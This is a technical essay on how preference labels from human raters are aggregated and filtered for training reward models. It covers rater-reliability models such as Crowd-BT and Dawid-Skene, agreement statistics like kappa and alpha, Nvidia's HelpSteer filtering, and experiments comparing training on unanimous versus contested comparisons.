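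Both averages also give more weight to clear items. An item's clarity is the average agreement among the raters who judged it, with better raters counting for more. Better raters also count for more when a rater's agreement with other raters is averaged. Because rater and item scores depend on each other, the calculation starts with every score at 1 and repeats until the scores stop changing.

*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives an example. If 19 of 20 raters choose one label, CrowdTruth heavily penalizes the one who disagrees. If the answers divide evenly, it penalizes each rater less for disagreeing. CrowdTruth therefore protects raters on items where disagreement is common, but gives much less protection to a rater whose view is rare.

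Suppose all ten members of the example panel reported their preferences without error. The worker quality scores would be about 0.95 for group A and 0.62 for group B. Without any weighting they would be 0.92 and 0.54, so the allowance for ambiguity helps group B a little. Part of that benefit disappears as the calculation repeats. The clarity of a contested comparison starts at 0.64 but rises to 0.73, because the model gives group B's dissent less weight as their scores fall.

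### Versions for comparisons

The models so far treat each pair of responses as a separate question. They learn nothing about a response from how it fared against others. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the Bradley-Terry formula with a measure of each rater's quality. In their model, Crowd-BT, the probability that rater k prefers A to B is

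η_k × P(A beats B) + (1 - η_k) × P(B beats A)

Here η_k is the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference, and the two other probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula. A perfect rater has an η_k near 1, and one who clicks at random has an η_k near 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe raters with an η_k near 0 as malicious or poorly informed, and the model reverses their answers.

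Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly in a test using 12,728 judgements from 624 raters about which of two texts was harder to read. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 68.2% correctly, and Bradley-Terry after a majority vote on each pair ordered 66.9% correctly. In a simulation where raters were right only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly when it started with every rater treated as reliable, because it treated the inaccurate majority as correct and reversed the good raters' judgements. It ordered 90% correctly when it started from each rater's results on five gold items.

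That fix worked because the gold answers could be taken from the simulated items' true scores. For contested preferences, the choice of gold answers determines whose taste the model treats as correct. If group A's answers fix the scores, and a member of group B who rates only contested comparisons matches the consensus 10% of the time, that rater's η falls towards 0.1. The model then counts the rater's careful vote for one response as strong evidence for the other.

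Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, pointed out that Crowd-BT treats a rater who often favours the left side of the screen as a random clicker, and so wastes the rater's unbiased answers. Their refinement, factorBT, estimates how often each rater judges the items and how often the rater reacts to something irrelevant, such as screen position. They also observed that people who dislike a popular document may be neither spam raters nor malicious. Bradley-Terry models allow for this by making the outcome of each comparison a matter of chance, but they assume the same chance for everyone, so a person who always prefers the less popular item still looks like a poor judge.

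Modelling raters' noise does not always improve rankings. When Ustalov and colleagues tested their version of factorBT, it ranked people by age from photographs slightly better than plain Bradley-Terry but ranked the reading texts slightly worse. Researchers are still developing these models. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds rater quality to a Bayesian form of Bradley-Terry with fast updates, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still uses Crowd-BT as a baseline.

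### Rater reliability in reward learning

A reward model already contains Bradley-Terry scores, so a developer can add rater reliability to it directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, describes several studies that give each rater a parameter β for reliability or expertise. In the usual form, β multiplies the difference between the two scores:

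P(rater j prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β_j × (r_A - r_B)))

A rater with a β of zero answers at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the response with the higher score. Unlike η in Crowd-BT, β makes errors common when the two scores are close and rare when they are far apart, which describes honest mistakes more naturally. Like η, though, it penalizes minority raters, who may firmly prefer a response that the shared reward model scores much lower. Each such choice lowers the estimate of β.

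*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model almost unchanged to preference labels. The model assigns each comparison a hidden true preference for A, for B or for neither, and each rater a three-by-three confusion matrix. A rater's reliability is the average of their probabilities of answering correctly for each of the three true preferences. The method drops comparisons whose inferred label is a tie, then gives more training weight to those where reliable raters agree. If the five raters of the goldfish poems were equally reliable and the couplets remained the inferred winner, the three-to-two vote would get a training weight of 0.51, and a unanimous vote would get 0.88.

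On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, the average reliability was 0.646. The method counted 29% of comparisons as ties and therefore discarded them, up from 12% under an ordinary vote. Training on the resulting labels raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered another's from 78.2% to 77.1%. A language model judges Arena-Hard's answers, so these win rates cannot show whether the method discounted legitimate preferences.

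Huang and colleagues describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but their equations still score every rater against it. They also list cultural background, alongside ability and attention, as a source of differences in reliability, so a rater from a less common culture could look unreliable. They argue that raters who receive many ambiguous comparisons will not be penalized unfairly, but the model has no term for difficulty. When the model assigns A and B equal probability, either answer counts as half right, which lowers a good rater's score.

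The reliability scores also require enough answers from each rater and a record of who gave each answer. Most of the very low scores in MultiPref belonged to raters who had judged only a few items. HelpSteer2, the other dataset in the study, does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated each answer position in the record as one rater. Each of the resulting six "raters" may combine many people.

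### Which assumptions the extensions relax

In Dawid-Skene, a rater has the same error rates on every item with the same true label. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a difficulty for each item, so that a mistake on a hard item lowers a rater's estimated accuracy less. This would reduce the penalty on group B, but it would still misdescribe the contested comparisons. In GLAD, every rater's answers get closer to guesses as an item gets harder, whereas each group in the panel answers the contested items as consistently as any others.

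Other models relax the assumption that raters make errors independently. CoNAL (2021) separates confusions that raters share from those specific to one rater. If many raters misread the same ambiguous instruction, the model need not count their matching answers as independent evidence for a label. But it still treats the shared pattern as confusion, even when that pattern reflects a shared taste.

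A majority can also be wrong because only a few people have the relevant knowledge. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, ask people both to answer a question and to predict how others will answer. For a yes-or-no question, their basic rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most common answer. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg can also expect this mistake, so "no" receives more votes than the group predicted. This rule could identify the correct answer to a factual question when only a minority knows it. The method is designed for questions with one correct answer, so it cannot settle which goldfish poem is better for people with different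 tastes.

Only models that allow several shared answers per item relax the assumption that each item has one true label. Ivey and colleagues give each known group its own true label for every item, while *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026) finds clusters of like-minded raters from their answers. In the example panel, a model of this kind could treat the 82% agreement between the two members of group B as evidence of a shared preference and estimate their accuracy at 0.90.

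## What agreement statistics measure

The scores and models described so far grade individual raters. Buyers also want to know whether a different set of raters would have produced much the same labels. For this they use inter-rater reliability, which is measured over the whole dataset. Researchers usually correct it for chance, because two people who click at random still match on half of all two-way choices on average.

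### The formulas

Percent agreement, P_o, is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more raters, it is the average over all pairs. It does not correct for chance agreement, so 75% agreement on a choice between two options is a much weaker result than 75% on a choice among twenty.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the best-known correction, kappa, in 1960:

κ = (P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)

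P_e is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when their agreement equals P_e, and negative when it is lower. Suppose one rater picks the left-hand response on 80 of 100 comparisons, another picks it on 40, and they agree on 60. P_e is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or 0.29. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters but requires the same number of answers for every item.

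Plain kappa suits unordered categories. On a rating scale it counts a near miss as complete disagreement, so Cohen later added weights:

κ_w = 1 - (Σ w_ij × O_ij)/(Σ w_ij × E_ij), with w_ij = (i - j)²

Here O_ij is the share of items that the first rater marked i and the second marked j. E_ij is the share expected if each rater gave each score just as often but ignored the items. With quadratic weights, a one-point gap is weighted 1 and a three-point gap is weighted 9. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models for geographic data on ease of access. Whenever they disagreed, their scores were one level apart, and the weighted kappa was 0.912.

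Quadratic weights can mislead on a preference scale. On Anthropic's eight-point scale, the penalty is only 1 when two raters mark 4 and 5, although they prefer opposite responses, and 9 when they mark 5 and 8, although they prefer the same one. A buyer who will train only on which response won should compute kappa only on which response each rater preferred.

Alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed, starts from disagreement:

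α = 1 - D_o/D_e

D_o is the average distance between two answers to the same item. D_e is the average distance between two answers drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of rater or item. The buyer chooses how to measure distance. For a two-way choice it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical ratings it is usually the squared difference. When five raters split three to two over the goldfish poems, six of the ten pairs disagree, so the item contributes an average distance of 0.6 to D_o.

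Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, so it suits a preference dataset in which each rater saw different comparisons. For two raters, it roughly equals Cohen's kappa only if both use the same mix of answers, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, equates the two. The two raters above, who picked the left side 80% and 40% of the time, have a kappa of 0.29 but an alpha of 0.17. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, prefer the lower figure because they regard differing habits as a form of unreliability. Kappa allows for those differences by including each rater's habits in P_e.

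### The prevalence problem

Suppose two raters check 100 responses for safety. Both call the same 90 responses safe. On each of the other ten, one rater says safe and the other unsafe, five times each way. They agree on 90% of the responses. But each rater calls 95% of the responses safe, so

P_e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

κ = (0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) = -0.05

Kappa is slightly below zero even though the raters agreed on 90% of the responses. If they had instead agreed that 45 responses were safe and 45 were unsafe, kappa would have been 0.80 with the same 90% agreement.

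Real datasets produce almost the same figures. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two reviewers each approved 95.0% of the items and agreed on 90.4%, but kappa was -0.011.

The reason is easiest to see for numerical ratings. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that in a simple statistical model, alpha is the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between items:

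α = (variance between items)/(variance between items + variance of raters' errors)

If the items barely differ, even small errors make up most of the variation. Weighting disagreements by their size does not solve this. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two raters scored the form of legal summaries. They gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but the weighted kappa was -0.11. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an alpha of -0.043 for scores from 0 to 10, although 92% of the pairs of scores were within one point.

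Many researchers respond by changing how they estimate chance agreement. AC1, which Kilem Gwet introduced in 2001, sets it at 2p(1 - p) for a two-way label, where p is the overall share of one label. PABAK fixes it at 0.5. The two safety raters get 0.89 on AC1 and 0.80 on PABAK. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers agreed about hallucinations in 74% of answers, yet Fleiss's kappa was negative, so the researchers relied on AC1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa and alpha but adds raw agreement because safety labels are often heavily imbalanced.

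Some papers defend kappa. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found 95.1% agreement between AI systems where chance alone would have given 93.0%, and calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 "more honest" than the raw figure. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that AC1 and PABAK can be positive even when raters answer independently, which is a serious drawback for a buyer worried about spam. If two raters ignored the responses and called 95% of them safe at random, they would match on 90.5%, and their AC1 would be 0.895, slightly higher than the 0.890 scored by the pair in the example.

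Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose a statistic before seeing the results and to examine agreement on each label separately. In the safety example, agreement on each label is more informative than any of the coefficients. The two raters never agreed that a response was unsafe, so their labels provide no evidence that they can recognise unsafe responses. There may have been hardly any to recognise. A buyer can check this by giving both raters more responses that are likely to be unsafe.

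For preference labels, the size of the problem depends on how the buyer names the options. Suppose two raters compare a new model with an old one 100 times. Both prefer the new model on the same 90 comparisons. They disagree on the other ten, with each rater preferring the new model on five. If the labels are "new" and "old", kappa is -0.05. If the labels are "left" and "right" and the software has shuffled the sides, each label comes up about half the time, so P_e is 0.5 and the same judgements give a kappa of 0.80. The lower figure measures whether the raters agree on the exceptions to the new model's usual win, and the higher one measures whether they agree on which response is better. With shuffled sides, kappa is 2P_o - 1, which is percent agreement on a different scale.

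### Where 0.67 and 0.80 came from

Guides to labelling often treat 0.667 and 0.80 as pass marks. Both figures come from Krippendorff's work in content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as newspaper articles. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the higher figure to a remark in his 1980 textbook. Researchers in his field coded texts by hand and then looked for correlations between the coded variables. Krippendorff observed that these correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. His argument assumed that the disagreement was random. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) had recommended kappa to computational linguists because content analysts used it, and they adopted the cut-offs along with it.

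Krippendorff later advised researchers to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8, but he did not think one minimum suited every purpose. In one example, five people rated how competitive a political challenger looked in 40 newspaper articles, and alpha was 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80 and a 1% chance that it was below 0.70, so the same data would fall short of a minimum of 0.80 but meet one of 0.70. Alpha also depended on the distance assigned to each mismatch, and would have been 0.48 if every mismatch had counted equally.

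Some current guides turn the bands into rules. *Krippendorff’s alpha*, a guide from the data-labelling company Appen, tells buyers to set a threshold before labelling begins, which at least prevents them from adjusting it to fit the result. If alpha is below 0.667, it tells them to revise the guidelines and relabel rather than use the data. Labelbox lists the same bands in an article that covers preference data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) applies 0.667 and 0.8 to judgements of whether a summary suits a reader's level of knowledge. It concedes that these judgements are subjective, but says that an alpha of 0.681 "comfortably exceeds" the 0.667 threshold.

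These standards are demanding for two-way preferences. With balanced labels, an alpha of 0.667 requires 83% agreement and an alpha of 0.80 requires 90%. The three groups of OpenAI raters and researchers who agreed on 73% to 77% of comparisons would score only about 0.45 to 0.55. Even a panel drawn entirely from group A, whose members share every preference and make errors 10% of the time, would score 0.64, so Appen would discard its labels, although the *Hitchhiker's Guide* would accept them.

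*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked how people read responses before choosing between them, found an alpha of 0.25, which the researchers considered normal for a subjective task. Their participants matched the original dataset's labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement the dataset's creators reported.

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, call such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. They surveyed papers that introduced text datasets and found that most reported alphas were below 0.667. About half of the papers that used agreement gave the value without interpreting it. Others chose their own adjectives, and some called values below 0.3 reasonable.

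### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if other raters from the same pool, given the same instructions, would largely reproduce them, and valid if they capture the judgement the developer needs. Preference labels can be reliable without being valid. If every rater picks the longer response to save time, alpha will be close to 1, and the reward model will learn to favour length.

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, sets strict conditions for treating agreement as evidence of reliability. Raters must work independently, using only the same written instructions. They should be easy to replace and numerous enough to cover the diversity of the people who will rely on the data. Agreement will be deceptively high if raters know one another or settle doubts by consensus.

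Good management of raters breaks some of these conditions. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters training and a shared chat room, which probably made their labels more useful. But the agreement among these raters may overstate how well newcomers would do with the written instructions alone.

Validity also depends on whose judgement counts. Labelbox compares reliability to darts that land close together and accuracy to darts that hit the bullseye, and says that the creator of a generative AI model ultimately decides where the bullseye is. That standard works if the labels are supposed to follow a company's rules. If they are supposed to represent the public's preferences, agreement between the company and its own raters does not show that the labels are valid.

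### Noise and division

A single coefficient also cannot show why raters disagree. In the example panel, pairs of raters agree on about 75% of items on average. Now imagine ten raters who all belong to one group and each slip 14.5% of the time. Their average agreement is the same:

0.855² + 0.145² ≈ 0.75

With balanced labels, kappa and alpha are about 0.50 for both panels. The best response to the disagreement, however, is completely different.

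| | Example panel: two groups, 10% slips | One group, 14.5% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise agreement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kappa or alpha | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agreement within a group | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Agreement between groups | 0.63 | No second group |
| Items on which a vote of all ten picks a response that every rater's group prefers | 70% | 99% |

A majority vote can remove nearly all the noise from the one-group panel, but in the example panel it overrules group B on nearly every contested comparison.

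The difference also matters for training. Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 artificial items, each with a known correct label from a set of five. They added errors to the labels, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items, and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network mostly did not learn them, and it scored higher against the correct labels than against the flawed ones. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Because the test labels had the same flaw, the network's measured accuracy could be higher than its real accuracy. This happened at reliabilities that researchers usually tolerate and, when the pattern to be learned was weak, even at reliabilities above 0.8.

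The usual kappa threshold can therefore exclude noisy data that would be usable for training and admit data that teach a model a systematic error. Labels from a divided panel also contain a pattern. A reward model trained on the example panel's majority votes would learn group A's taste, and this would raise its score in a test on further votes from the same panel.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree, and testing whether one rater's answers are associated with the other's. This test does not work for preferences between two options, because whenever two raters disagree, one must have chosen A and the other B, so the association is always perfect. The buyer has to compare many pairs of raters instead.

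### Common misuses and better uses

Hayes and Krippendorff want a reliability statistic not to depend on which raters took part. Alpha therefore treats raters as interchangeable, which makes it poorly suited to deciding which of them to keep. The usual workaround is to compute a rater's kappa with each of the other raters and take the average. In the example panel, this average is 0.55 for a member of group A and 0.30 for a member of group B, so it has the same fault as the plain agreement score.

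The full table of pairwise kappas is more useful than these averages. A rater who clicks at random has a kappa of about 0 with everyone. The two members of group B have a kappa of 0.26 with each member of group A, but 0.64 with each other. If a group has only one member in the pool, the table cannot distinguish that rater from a member of group A who slipped on 34% of the items, because both would have a kappa of 0.26 with every colleague.

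Buyers who need a threshold can base it on earlier data from the same kind of task and on what the labels are for. They should also report a margin of error for the agreement value. In Klie and colleagues' survey, about half of the agreement values computed on only part of a dataset used 200 items or fewer. If two raters agree on 75% of 200 balanced choices, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.38 to 0.62. On the Landis and Koch scale, which many papers cite, the bottom of that range is "fair" and the top is "substantial".

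Low agreement does not by itself mean bad work, though Labelbox says that it most likely comes from poor instructions, training or execution, even for preference data. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, distinguish subjective tasks from those with one best answer, and treat high agreement as a goal only for the latter. A buyer who knows something about the raters' backgrounds can compute agreement within and between groups, as studies of demographic differences do. High agreement within groups and low agreement between them suggest a real division. If agreement is low everywhere, unclear instructions or careless work become more likely, though tastes may also vary in ways the chosen groups do not capture. Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore such patterns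 in the data, as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

High agreement does not prove that labels are correct, either. Removing the two members of group B would raise the example panel's kappa from 0.50 to 0.64. James warns that tight deadlines can also inflate agreement, because hurried raters fall back on the same shortcuts. Braylan and colleagues describe a sensible second step of checking whether a sample of the labels that raters agreed on matches what the buyer wanted. If preference labels are meant to represent the public, the checkers should come from outside the rater pool.

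## Discarding outlying ratings and contested comparisons

A buyer can also use agreement to filter the data, either by discarding the ratings of an item that lie furthest from the rest or by discarding the whole item if its raters disagree too much. These filters can remove a minority rater's judgements even if the rater's overall score is high enough to keep the work. Nvidia has used both filters in its public datasets of rated model responses and has described the steps in unusual detail.

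### Nvidia's filters

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Each response started with three raters. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it. Nvidia and Scale AI then cut the data in three ways:

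- They kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely.
- Scale AI had people review every rating at least twice, and removed the ratings of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others.
- Nvidia dropped a prompt and both its responses if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the samples.

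About half of all ratings never reached the final dataset. Responses averaged 3.41 ratings. If that figure counts every rating collected, keeping three per response and dropping a tenth of the samples would remove only about a fifth of the ratings. Many of the other discarded ratings probably came from removed raters and failed reviews, for which Nvidia gives no separate figures.

The weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at the start, 0.706 after the first two cuts and 0.791 after the third. The first rise came partly from the cuts and partly from Nvidia clarifying its guidelines along the way, for example on how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear.

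For a companion dataset, the raters also compared the two responses directly, on a scale from -3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kept the three closest ratings of each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. For example, ratings of -3, -1, 2 and 3 leave -1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. They then averaged the three ratings, rounded the result and dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero. This selection raised kappa from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second, without any rater changing an answer.

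Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the same rule to a larger collection and published 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. They report a kappa of 0.890, which they credit to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to the filtering. They dropped comparisons with a wide spread of ratings because such a spread suggests that "the task was overly subjective or that annotators missed important aspects". Raters who missed something did the work badly, but they may have judged an overly subjective, and therefore contested, comparison well. The HelpSteer2 paper likewise describes the 2-point limit as a compromise, since raters can also differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences".

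Together, the two rules ensure that in every comparison left in the training data, all the remaining ratings favor the same response. Ratings on opposite sides of the scale can be within 2 points of each other only if they are -1 and 1. Three ratings that mix -1 and 1 average to either -1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, and Nvidia does not train on zeros. If three raters had called the goldfish couplets slightly better and two had said the same of the looser poem, the filter would keep the three matching ratings and record a unanimous preference for the couplets.

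### Why kappa rises even for random ratings

If five raters ignore the responses and flip coins to choose between them, at least three will always agree. A buyer who keeps the three votes most in agreement will record three matching votes on every comparison. Each response wins about half the time, so P_e is about 0.5 and kappa is a perfect 1. The usual correction for chance does not help because its formula does not adjust for how the buyer selected the votes.

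A finer scale weakens this effect but does not remove it. If five raters choose at random among Nvidia's six options, at least three will give the same rating only about 21% of the time. But at least three must fall on the same side of zero, and ratings on the same side never differ by more than 2 points. So a comparison with five valid ratings can never fail Nvidia's spread rule, however careless the raters were. The three closest of these random ratings would have a weighted kappa of about 0.89, almost the same as that of HelpSteer3-Preference.

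The spread rule is stricter when there are fewer raters. If the ratings were random, it would pass about 67% of comparisons with four ratings and 28% of those with three. Even with three raters, where the buyer has no outliers to discard, the comparisons that pass would have a kappa of about 0.83.

The raw kappa of 0.489 in HelpSteer2-Preference is good evidence that Nvidia's raters were not choosing at random, and it is the best estimate of how well the pool agreed. The figures of 0.878 and 0.890 describe only the ratings that were kept, so they don't measure how often a new rater from the same pool would agree with the published label.

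### An audit with held-out raters

A researcher can find out how often another rater would agree by withholding one rater's vote and comparing it with the others. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) did this with part of HelpSteer3-Preference to test whether strong preferences predict agreement better than weak ones. They withheld each rater's vote in turn and, whenever the remaining raters all preferred the same response, checked whether the withheld rater did too.

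| Average strength of the other raters' preference | Withheld votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

They also compared the final labels with the raters who had formed them and found 100% agreement at every strength. They did not use that result in their conclusions because the comparison was not independent.

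The withheld votes were not fully independent either. According to Nvidia's *HelpSteer 3* page, the public data include at most three individual preferences per comparison, so every vote in the audit had already passed the filter. Under the 2-point limit, a dissenting vote can remain only if it is -1 and the other two are 1, or the reverse. If the other two raters had an average strength above 1.5, Nvidia would already have removed the comparison or the dissenting vote, so the two results of 100% were the only ones possible.

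The totals also imply that only 118 of the 2,467 comparisons still contained a dissenting vote after filtering. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their 100% results do not mean raters agreed on everything in HelpSteer3, since they counted only cases where the other raters were unanimous. To measure agreement in the pool, researchers would also need the discarded votes, such as those in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines.

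### The case for filtering

A buyer may still reasonably filter ratings, giving up a fair picture of the raters to get a better reward model. Nvidia required several raters per response because its early experiments suggested that inconsistent ratings make it harder for a model to learn which responses deserve high scores.

Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 did very well on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tests in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. A version of Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had only one rater per response. But HelpSteer2 also had newer responses and mostly different prompts, so the comparison does not show how much the filter contributed.

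In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. That is a substantial loss, but a modest one for so much noise. Most buyers have far less noise in their data, so they would gain less by removing it.

Some recorded labels are also wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a label if two reward models support it and reverses it if they do not. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of its reversals. The reversed labels were therefore mostly errors rather than minority tastes. Because the filter relies on models instead of a vote among raters, these results are only weak evidence of how often an outlying rater is wrong.

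Filtering is easier to defend when the buyer has told raters exactly what to judge. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave raters a written criterion for each comparison and removed 15% of the samples because the raters could not agree on a winner. Raters who disagree about whether a response meets a stated criterion are more likely to have made a mistake, or to have been given a vague criterion, than raters who disagree about which poem is better.

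### Training on agreed and contested comparisons

Researchers can test a filter directly by training the same model on data with different levels of agreement. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) did so in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using OpenAI's older comparisons of summaries. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced mix of levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons, chosen at random without filtering for agreement.

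The model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. The reward models also learned different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For relevance (whether a summary picks out the important content), the correlation was 0.74 for the mixed set, 0.51 for the high-agreement set and 0.09 for the low-agreement set. But for factual consistency, it was 0.75 for the high-agreement set and only 0.35 for the mixed set.

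Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn to spot little besides crude faults. When people divide evenly on a pair, the recorded winner is close to arbitrary. The random set resembled the mixed one, so the study gives buyers little reason to aim for a particular balance, but it is evidence against keeping only the pairs with the highest agreement.

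A later experiment on detecting sexist posts supports the same conclusion, although it trained a classifier and not a reward model. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) used posts that six people had each labelled as sexist or not. They trained GPT-4o with DPO to prefer the majority's label over the opposite one, then tested it on 692 posts not filtered for agreement. The scores below are F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

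| Training data | Pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Only posts with a three-to-three split | 665 | 0.653 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Half ranked most reliable | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| 30% ranked most reliable | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| All posts | 5,536 | 0.821 |

The reliability ranking depended mostly on agreement among the raters. Training only on evenly split posts made the model worse than no training, but those posts made up only 12% of the full set and did no measurable harm there. The bottom four results in the table are statistically tied, so the filter reduced the amount of training data without improving the model, and a random cut to the same size gave the same reduction.

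*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives the closest test of the question for chatbots. The project trains models to play characters in social conversations. Its developers had three raters judge which of two responses was more engaging. They trained reward models on only the unanimous comparisons, on all the labels including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen label per comparison. They tested each model on two sets, one with a random label for every comparison and one with only unanimous comparisons. One type of reward model scored each response separately, and the other processed both together.

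| Training data | Separate scoring, unfiltered test | Separate scoring, unanimous test | Joint scoring, unfiltered test | Joint scoring, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous comparisons | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label each | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The choice of training data made little difference, as no filtered or unfiltered version led by more than about 1.3 points on any test. Collecting a single rating per comparison would have produced nearly the same reward model as collecting three ratings per comparison and discarding those on which the raters disagreed. The developers add that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

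The choice of test set mattered much more. Training raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on the unanimous comparisons but by no more than 2.4 points on the unfiltered ones. The developers conclude that single ratings are too noisy to measure progress and recommend testing on unanimous comparisons. They are right about the noise, because when raters split two to one, even a model that always predicts the majority will match a randomly chosen label only two thirds of the time. But a unanimous test set leaves out every comparison on which raters disagreed, so it cannot show how the model handles them.

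Public benchmarks can also leave out contested comparisons. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) excluded comparisons on which three raters gave three different answers or most called a tie. RewardBench includes many pairs with a clear winner, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem. A high score on such tests shows that a reward model can recognise a better response when people agree on one.

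Dropping near-ties from training may also remove useful information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that adding a certain share of tied pairs improved reward models. From a tie, the model can learn that two scores should be close, which it cannot learn from clear wins. Restoring the conflicting votes may not be enough, though, because *Diverging Preferences* reports that reward models trained on every rater's label still favoured one side of contested comparisons about as strongly as they did on agreed ones.

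## Why raters disagree, and when agreement is a fair test

A buyer who discards a contested comparison loses little if the raters misread the responses, but loses useful information if they read carefully and wanted different things. Researchers have examined individual comparisons to learn why the raters disagreed and which of these causes is more common.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, groups the causes by where they arise. The item may be ambiguous, the task may have unclear instructions or too fine a scale, or the raters may differ in taste, background or care. A vague prompt or a loose instruction can therefore lower agreement scores even when every rater is careful. The causes also interact, since the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. The survey also separates systematic variation,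 which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, which it could not.

### What divided the raters of two datasets

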